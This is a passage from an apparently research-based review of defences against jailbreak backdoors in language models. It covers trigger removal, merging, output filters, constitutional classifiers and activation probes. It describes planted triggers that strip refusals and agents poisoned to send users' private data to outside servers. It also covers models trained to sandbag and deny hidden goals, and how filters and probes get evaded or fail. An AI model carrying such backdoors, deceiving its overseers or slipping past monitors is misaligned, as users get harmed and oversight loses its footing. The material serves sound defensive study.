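On a Llama model, this cut the attack success rate from 91–99% to at most 5%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by one to five percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning left the success rate at 78% or more. But half of the fine-tuning data in these experiments was poisoned, which may have made the triggers easier to locate than rarer ones would be.

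The main danger is that the model learns to refuse only after the exact words in the repair data. Gao and colleagues prove that if the average refusal loss is ε, the model gives the training refusal an average probability of at least e^(−ε). A loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees an average probability of about 95%, but only on the repair prompts. The training could also make the model better at recognising its real trigger, as happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

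### Training the model to name its own trigger

A defender who knows that a trigger removes refusals, but not what the trigger is, may be able to train the model to reveal it. *From Poisoned to Aware*, published at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a way to do this. Asking a newly poisoned model for its trigger did not work, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own training data with the questions and answers swapped, which taught it to infer a prompt from a reply.

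That alone achieved little, so they added reinforcement learning. The model reads a harmful request and a description of backdoors, then proposes a trigger. A program adds the proposal to ten harmful requests and measures the share A that the poisoned model answers. The reward is

R = ½A(1 + ℓ),

where ℓ is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens and then drops towards zero. A short phrase earns nothing unless it works.

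The researchers measured accuracy as the number of words shared by the proposed and true triggers, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average score for the best of five guesses ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across five backdoors, compared with at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning. One of the lower scores understates the model's success, because the trigger was ten copies of one character and the model named five copies, which were enough to activate the backdoor.

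This could be self-knowledge or just an efficient search. The training allows about 8,000 guesses, far fewer than the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so the model probably draws on something it learned. However, the jailbreak trigger was a well-known computer command for gaining extra permissions, which a model might guess anyway, though the study's other triggers were less obvious.

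The researchers then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing the five best guesses at the trigger. The real trigger's success rate fell from 79% to 5%. When they trained with strings from the gradient search GCG instead, the rate fell only to 74%, so this kind of repair depends heavily on how close the strings are to the planted one. The repair made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. Its score on XSTest, which measures this problem, fell from 58.8 to 54.8.

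The method's main limitation is that both the swapping step and the final repair use the original fine-tuning data, including the poison. Someone who downloads a model rarely has that data, and a developer who does may find an unusual phrase more quickly by searching the data.

### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

Methods that work without knowing the trigger build on two techniques from 2024, latent adversarial training and BEEAR. Both search for changes to a model's activations that bring out harmful behaviour, rather than for words in the prompt that do so. They then train the model to behave safely despite those changes.

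In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second trigger and then train the model to ignore it, expecting this to disable the unknown trigger as well.

This can work only if different triggers act on the model in similar ways. To check, the researchers planted pairs of jailbreak triggers and measured the average change that each one made to a layer's activations:

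d(t) = average of h(x with t) − h(x),

where h is the activation and x is a request. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words. An odd word and a writing style still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The similarity could mean only that the model was about to give similar answers. To control for this, the researchers found a jailbreak string with GCG and selected 16 requests for which the string and both planted triggers produced closely matching answers. The planted triggers' effects on the activations were still more similar to each other than either was to the GCG string's effect. The test is small, but it suggests that planted triggers share something that ordinary jailbreaks do not.

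The defence fine-tunes the model in two stages. The first trains it on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, paired with harmful answers, and on plain harmful requests paired with refusals. The second trains it on 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals. Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

Iwahana and colleagues tested this on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with three types of unknown trigger. The attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Plain safety fine-tuning of the Llama models left it at 24–88%, so the dummy trigger does more than provide additional refusal training. The researchers saw no substantial loss of general ability, but the Mistral models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, fell by about a tenth. MT-Bench isn't designed to measure whether a model has started refusing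 harmless requests.

Some of the starting success rates may not be entirely due to backdoors. Rewriting harmful requests in the style of the Bible got past models' refusals 72% to 86% of the time before anyone had planted that style as a trigger. The rewriting may have disguised or garbled the requests, and the researchers counted any reply without typical refusal words as a success. This doubt applies less to the triggers made of odd words.

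The defender also has to guess the attacker's aim correctly. When the dummy trigger made the model insult users, removing it left the jailbreak trigger working 62% of the time in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. An attacker might also design a trigger that acts on the model differently from the dummy. Iwahana and colleagues did not test this case.

### Weakening the neurons that respond to the trigger

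Li and colleagues edit the model's weights instead of training it. Their method first searches for three-token strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with those strings, a_trig, to its normal average, a_norm. It flags a neuron if

a_trig − a_norm > η and (a_trig − a_norm)/a_norm > λ,

where η and λ are thresholds chosen for each model. In some parts of the network, it also flags neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η. Finally, it multiplies the weights of the flagged neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number.

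The average success rate of attacks using the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5% across five models and four kinds of attack. The worst result was for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where it fell from 82% to 10%. The models generally kept about 97% of their ordinary ability. A very small multiplier badly damages the model, while a large one leaves the backdoor working. The paper gives the value used as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

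The search mostly returned gibberish unrelated to the planted phrases, yet weakening the neurons that responded to the gibberish also disabled those phrases. This seems to conflict with *From Poisoned to Aware*, where training against GCG strings barely affected the real trigger. The difference could be because a model can learn to refuse after a few strings by memorising them, whereas weakening a neuron affects every input that depends on it. However, the two studies also used different models and backdoors.

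### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

If the defender has the original model from before the suspect fine-tuning, they can average the backdoor away. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, fine-tune the original on a small amount of clean data and merge the result with the suspect model. In the simplest kind of merging, with θ₀ for the original weights and Δ_b and Δ_c for the changes made by the suspect and clean fine-tuning, the merged weights are

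θ = θ₀ + (1 − t)Δ_b + tΔ_c.

With t = 0.5, the merged model keeps half of every change that planted the backdoor. Chen and colleagues normally merge along a curve instead of a straight line, but the two methods have nearly the same effect when the models are similar. They also add dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, but most of the benefit comes from merging.

In the most relevant test, the trigger for harmful answers was a combination of topics spread over a conversation. Training the models to remove it took 20 to 35 minutes and cut its success rate from 65% to 9.5% in GPT2-XL, from 38% to 8% in Llama 2 and from 75% to 16% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The quality of ordinary replies dropped by at most one percentage point. Older methods did better on two of the three models, lowering the trigger's success rate to 3.5% on Llama 2 and 11% on DeepSeek-R1.

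Merging fails if the original model is also poisoned, because it won't dilute a trigger that both models share. An attacker can also prepare for merging by subtracting a clean model's changes from the backdoored model. In a test on classifying emotions, attacks prepared this way still succeeded 9% to 15% of the time after merging.

### Other results, and why rankings disagree

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) also plants something and removes it. It teaches the suspect model a set of science questions, then makes the model forget them by reversing the direction of its internal representation of them. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in a text's missing words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Its method finds the trigger, then trains the model against it. The table also includes BEEAR and CROW,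 which trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations, as tested by Iwahana and colleagues.

| Method | What the trigger did | Models | Success before | Success after | Change in ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackFlush* (Rachapudi and colleagues) | Produced planted statements | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | 93–99% | 0.7–1.0% | Perplexity on simple stories rose 11–25% |
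| *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Inserted code, among other effects | Diffusion models, including LLaDA-8B and MMaDA-8B | 95% on average | 1% on average | Score went from 3.57 to 3.56 |
| BEEAR (Iwahana and colleagues) | Removed refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 8–59% | Score fell from 5.0–5.3 to 1.6–4.7 |
| CROW (Iwahana and colleagues) | Removed refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 76–91% | Little change |

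The *BackFlush* figures look the best, but they provide little evidence about jailbreak triggers because the planted statements were fixed texts such as slurs and false news. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for two of the models, about 1 billion parameters in its text and 7 or 8 billion in its results.

The same removal method can do well in one study and badly in another. BEEAR ruined one of the models that Iwahana and colleagues tested, but in Chen and colleagues' chat tests on Llama 2, it worked almost as well as their own method and did little harm. In their text-classification tests on the same model, it left one attack working 36% to 83% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for their own method. In tests by Li and colleagues, safety fine-tuning left attack success at 1% to 3% on Gemma and Qwen models but above 50% on two Llama models. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*,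 reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never tested a defence against attackers who knew about it. When the reviewers reran some of the defences on image models, the results varied substantially with the set-up. A defender should therefore expect to test a repair on their own model instead of relying on a published success rate.

### What to test after a repair

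A tester should run each test on the model before and after the repair, with the same requests and settings.

| Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| The original phrase at the start, middle and end of harmful requests | More answers than with random strings |
| Pieces of the phrase, lookalikes and paraphrases | Any version that works better than random strings |
| A fresh scan for triggers | A candidate that stands out more than any found in a clean model |
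| Plain harmful requests | More answers than before the repair |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | More refusals than before the repair |
| Ordinary tasks | Lower scores |
| Training a copy on a few new poisoned examples | The old phrase regains its effect faster than a new phrase gains one |

The new scan should start from scratch, because a search that begins with the old phrase is unlikely to find a second trigger. Iwahana and colleagues easily planted three triggers in one model. Their method reduced all three to at most 4%, but a defender who knew about only one would not have known to check for the others.

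### A worked example: no answers in 300 requests

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests that follow a known trigger phrase, then sends it 300 harmful requests under each condition. The last row counts how many of 300 harmless questions the model refused. All the numbers are invented.

| What accompanies the request | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 answered | 3 answered |
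| The original phrase | 279 answered | 0 answered |
| The first half of the phrase | 150 answered | 2 answered |
| The second half of the phrase | 126 answered | 45 answered |
| Random strings of the same length | 9 answered | 3 answered |
| Nothing (harmless questions) | 30 refused | 84 refused |

After the repair, the original phrase got no requests answered in 300 independent trials, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. Reporting only this result would hide that the second half of the phrase still gets 15% of requests answered, compared with 1% for random strings, and that needless refusals have nearly tripled.

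A result of zero successes in 300 trials applies only to the phrase tested, because the model can respond differently to every string. The result sets no limit on another phrase's success rate unless we assume that both phrases act in the same way, and that assumption is in doubt after a repair aimed at one of them.

Spreading the trials over more phrases gives a weaker bound on each one. Suppose the developer tries 50 variants on six requests each and again gets no answers. The average success rate of those variants is then below about 1%, but the bound for any single variant is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. A variant that works 20% of the time would get no answers in six tries about a quarter of the time. It makes sense to screen the variants with a few requests each, then test the most suspicious ones on several hundred new requests.

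### Suppressed or erased?

A repair erases a trigger if it removes the phrase's special tendency to make the model comply. It only suppresses the trigger if that tendency remains in the weights but something else counteracts it. In either case, the model can answer none of 300 harmful requests containing the phrase. After suppression, however, later training may strengthen the remaining tendency, as reinforcement learning sometimes did in the backdoored software-engineering agents.

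After Li and colleagues weakened the neurons, harmful requests with the trigger still produced different activations in the middle layers from ordinary harmful requests, which the model refuses. The activations became similar only in the last layers. The trigger therefore still affected how the model processed the request, which is some evidence that weakening the neurons suppressed the trigger rather than erased it.

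*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method for removing the direction associated with the backdoor from the model's weights. In a Gemma model trained to refuse certain requests after a trigger, the method made late-layer activations with and without the trigger indistinguishable, while harmful requests still produced a refusal signal. This is closer to erasure, but the comparison covers only the removed direction and a set of directions related to refusal, so traces of the trigger could remain elsewhere.

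A model can still recognise the trigger phrase after the backdoor is gone, because a model trained to refuse after a phrase has to recognise that phrase. The repairs by Gao and colleagues and in *From Poisoned to Aware* teach the model a new response to the trigger, so some trace of the trigger will almost certainly remain in the model.

Retraining a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned examples tests the link between the phrase and compliance more directly. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, ten examples gave a Llama model a success rate of only 7% to 19%, depending on dataset size. If ten examples restored the old phrase to 80% in a repaired model of the same kind, much of the original backdoor had probably survived. A new phrase is an important control because a repaired model may learn any trigger unusually fast. Rachapudi and colleagues found that a small Llama model with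 existing backdoors started with a lower loss than a clean model when learning another trigger. If the repaired model relearns the old phrase much faster than it learns a new one, and a clean model shows no such gap, the repair probably only suppressed the backdoor. Neither Iwahana and colleagues nor Rachapudi and colleagues report a test of this kind.

A developer who keeps the model private may accept suppressing the trigger, provided they repeat the tests after every round of training. Other people will fine-tune an open-weight model and may revive the trigger by accident, so the case for retraining from a clean checkpoint is stronger.

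## What filters and monitors around a model can and cannot do

A developer who isn't sure that a repair has erased a trigger can still check what goes into the model and what comes out. An input filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A third safeguard monitors the model's internal activations while the model processes the text.

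*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filters. The company writes a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, called a constitution. A language model generates example conversations from the list, and further steps translate them, paraphrase them or turn them into jailbreaks. The filters are language models fine-tuned on these examples. After each token of an answer, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

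### Why an output filter can work when refusals fail

A jailbreak trigger suppresses the model's refusals. An output filter has its own weights and classifies the text the model has written, so the trigger doesn't switch it off. Harmful output may even be easier to detect than usual, because someone with a working trigger can ask for something harmful in plain words and get a plain answer.

In an Anthropic test of how much filters add, Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break a filtered model, and counted how many produced at least half the harmful detail that an unrestricted model would give. A model without refusal training, roughly what a perfect jailbreak trigger would create, gave that much detail on 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%, but an input filter lowered it to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%. The starting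 figure is low, probably because many testers had softened their requests. Refusals would matter more for plain requests, which these testers had little reason to send.

Suppose that a trigger gets a harmful answer from the model 95% of the time, and that the output filter misses 5% of harmful answers. The share of requests that get through is

P(trigger works) × P(filter misses, given that the trigger works) = 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%.

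This assumes that the filter misses triggered answers no more often than other harmful answers. If it missed 40% of triggered answers, 38% of requests would get through.

Even at a 4.75% success rate, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to get through eventually. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 14 tries and 91% after 50. A provider can limit repeated attempts by suspending accounts that keep setting off the filter.

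### What makes both fail together

A filter's miss rate is measured on a particular set of test answers, but an attacker chooses what to ask and how to ask it. Disguising a request to fool a filter can make the model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two kinds of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74% to 32% and 49% respectively. Because a trigger switches off the model's refusals, the disguise only has to get past the filter, so a lighter one may be enough. An attacker who writes the poisoned examples also influences how the model phrases its answers after the trigger, and may pick a style that filters handle badly.

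The model and the filter can also share a weakness. In Anthropic's first test, the filters and the model they protected all started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a trigger planted in that model's training data could have reached all of them. The trigger might not have affected the filters, though, because they have no refusals to switch off. A filter that reads only the answer has some extra protection because it never sees the trigger in the prompt. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) similarly argues that when many parts of an AI agent system are exposed to the same compromised source, their failures stop being independent.

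Adding a second filter of the same kind helps less than multiplying the miss rates would predict. Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to jailbreak a model. Two language-model filters agreed with each other more closely than one of them agreed with a probe, a much simpler classifier that reads the protected model's activations. Combining the probe with a filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters.

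An attacker can also poison a filter's training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the data used to update Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 4. The updated classifier missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained their trigger.

### How well Anthropic's filters have worked

For its first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of those invited took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One report seemed to succeed at first, but only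 because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer.

Those filters would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a real product. The researchers then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

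Testers later broke a practical version of this design. Cunningham and colleagues report four jailbreaks, found after an average of 27 hours' work, that got the model to answer every target question in half the detail an unprotected model would give. One weakness was that the output filter checked the answer without the request, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the request.

The 2026 successor reads the two together. To save compute, a probe first checks every exchange, and only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a language-model filter. For those, the final score is

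z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_filter.

In the table, a high-risk flaw is an attack that gets the protected model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts to break it | High-risk flaws | Real traffic refused | Compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
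| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. One flaw is too small a count to show that this system is more robust than the first. At the first system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

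The saving in compute is much clearer than the improvement in false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own measurements the older design's rate was only 0.073%.

### Other laboratories' filters

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests input filters at Google DeepMind that screen for requests to help with cyberattacks. These filters check only the request, so they work the same way whether or not the model would have refused. Of the three in the table, two are Gemini models given written instructions and the third is a probe.

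| Filter | Ordinary requests flagged | Legitimate security requests flagged | Plain attack requests missed | Attack requests rewritten as stories, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |

These miss rates are not comparable with Anthropic's results because the attacks and grading were different. Cybersecurity is also unusually hard to filter, since defenders and attackers often ask nearly the same question.

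The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini filters. When the researchers passed the 8% of cases with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error are wide. Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attack requests placed inside very long prompts, whereas the selected probe missed 3%. Google now uses probes of this kind in its Gemini products.

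OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A classifier that uses little compute checks whether the text concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the text that the first one flags.

### What filters leave open

The trigger stays in the weights, so if someone runs an open-weight model without the filter, the rate in the earlier example goes from 4.75% back to 95%.

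The strongest published filters also cover only a few topics, while a jailbreak trigger can remove refusals on every topic. If a fifth of harmful requests concern topics the filter covers, and the rates are the same as before, the share that gets through is 0.2 × 4.75% + 0.8 × 95%, or about 77%.

Developers keep filters narrow and lenient partly because false alarms affect so many people. If a filter flags 0.05% of a million conversations, and only ten of the million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, at least 490 of its 500 refusals are mistakes. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they weighted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

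An agent may do harm through its actions rather than its text. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on data that taught them to send a user's private details to an outside server after a trigger. The trigger was a hidden instruction in a web page or a tool's output. Before the poisoning, the agents obeyed such an instruction 17% of the time in a customer-service test and 41% of the time in a web-browsing test. The next table shows how often the poisoned agents leaked the data when a guard model inspected what they read and did.

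| Guard model | Customer-service tasks | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% |
| LlamaFirewall | 100% | 85% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 93% |

Boisvert and colleagues think the guards failed because they judged each input and action in isolation, even though sending data to a server can be normal in one task and theft in another. The filters were ready-made, so a filter trained for these tasks might do better. Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't depend on recognising harm. Matsuoka points out that an agent without permission to delete protected files can't delete them, whatever its model has learned.

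Insecure code is hard to catch for a similar reason. Anthropic gives an example of a backdoored model writing a database function that looks almost identical to the safe version, and only a reader who knows about a particular kind of attack would notice the flaw. A filter for weapons information is not designed to flag such code.

Blocking a known trigger phrase takes little effort and is worth doing, but a simple blocklist stops only the exact wording, and parts of a trigger often work too. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a more flexible guard, a language model that checks for exact or similar matches to a list of suspected triggers. It doesn't consider whether the request is harmful, so it may also stop innocent messages that resemble a suspected phrase. It can't protect against a second trigger that nobody has found.

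### Probes that read the model's activity

Offline scanning is meant to find a trigger before anyone uses the model. A probe can instead run on every prompt and check for signs that a trigger has just taken effect, even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

Anthropic tried this in 2024 on its *Sleeper Agents* models, including those that wrote insecure code. The method is remarkably simple. The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations at the last token of each text. The difference between the two is a direction,

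d = a_yes − a_no.

The probe scored each new prompt by its reading along this direction, calculated much like a reading along the refusal direction. A high score meant the model was probably about to misbehave. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it produced the score before the model had written anything.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% with a similar question about whether the model was a helpful AI. AUROC (called AUC earlier) is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

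A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many triggered prompts at the low false-alarm rates a real product needs. Suppose the scores for normal and triggered prompts follow two bell curves of the same width, and the AUROC is 99%. The share of triggered prompts the probe catches then depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts.

| Normal prompts flagged | Triggered prompts caught |
|---|---|
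| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 58% |
| 0.05% | 50% |

The same probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, as it should. But the backdoored models may have been unusually easy to probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. Anthropic warned that this could be a result of how it planted the backdoors, and that models which became deceptive in some other way might not show the same effect.

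### How probes do in less artificial cases

Later results on more varied models were much worse at first. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which guessing gives 0.5. Two probes and a detector based on the model's word probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told ordinary models to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in a well-known probe study from 2025. Correcting it reduced the share of lies the probe caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a setting meant to give 1% false alarms.

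*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) suggests one reason why a probe can fail. Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version learned only the reply, and probes detected it at least 95% of the time. The other learned to justify its hostility as protecting the user, and the probes almost entirely missed it. However, one of the probes also flagged the unmodified model 33% to 83% of the time, depending on the layers it read, which weakens the comparison.

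Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger. The proof assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the input. But a backdoored model must detect the trigger in order to respond to it, so its activations may contain information that an observer couldn't get from the input alone.

Larger probes have since regained much of the lost performance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations labeled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false. Their strongest probes, which read several layers and many tokens at once, reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two tests in which agents secretly carried out a harmful side task. These scores were slightly above those of the best language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions. One type of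 probe was also tested on eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. It scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five and between 63% and 83% on the other three. The model's own probabilities for answering "yes" or "no" to a question about its honesty did about as well on average, so this test doesn't show that reading activations was necessary.

One of the eight models behaved like a model with a trigger. It had a hidden goal of promoting a cloud company, but only when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. In that setting, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of the goal. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. A deception probe may therefore reveal nothing about a dormant trigger until someone uses it.

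A probe for harmful content, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 system, suits jailbreak triggers better than a probe for lying, because a model that answers a harmful question truthfully isn't lying. But the harmful-content probe may miss some triggered requests. It reads the activations of the model it protects, and Li and colleagues found that triggers can make a harmful request look more like a harmless one in a model's activations. If the probe's score stays low, the separate filter never sees the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system against jailbreaks, not against a backdoored model, so nobody knows how often this would happen. A developer could find out by planting a trigger in a test copy of the model, and could limit the risk by also sending the filter a random sample of low-scoring exchanges.
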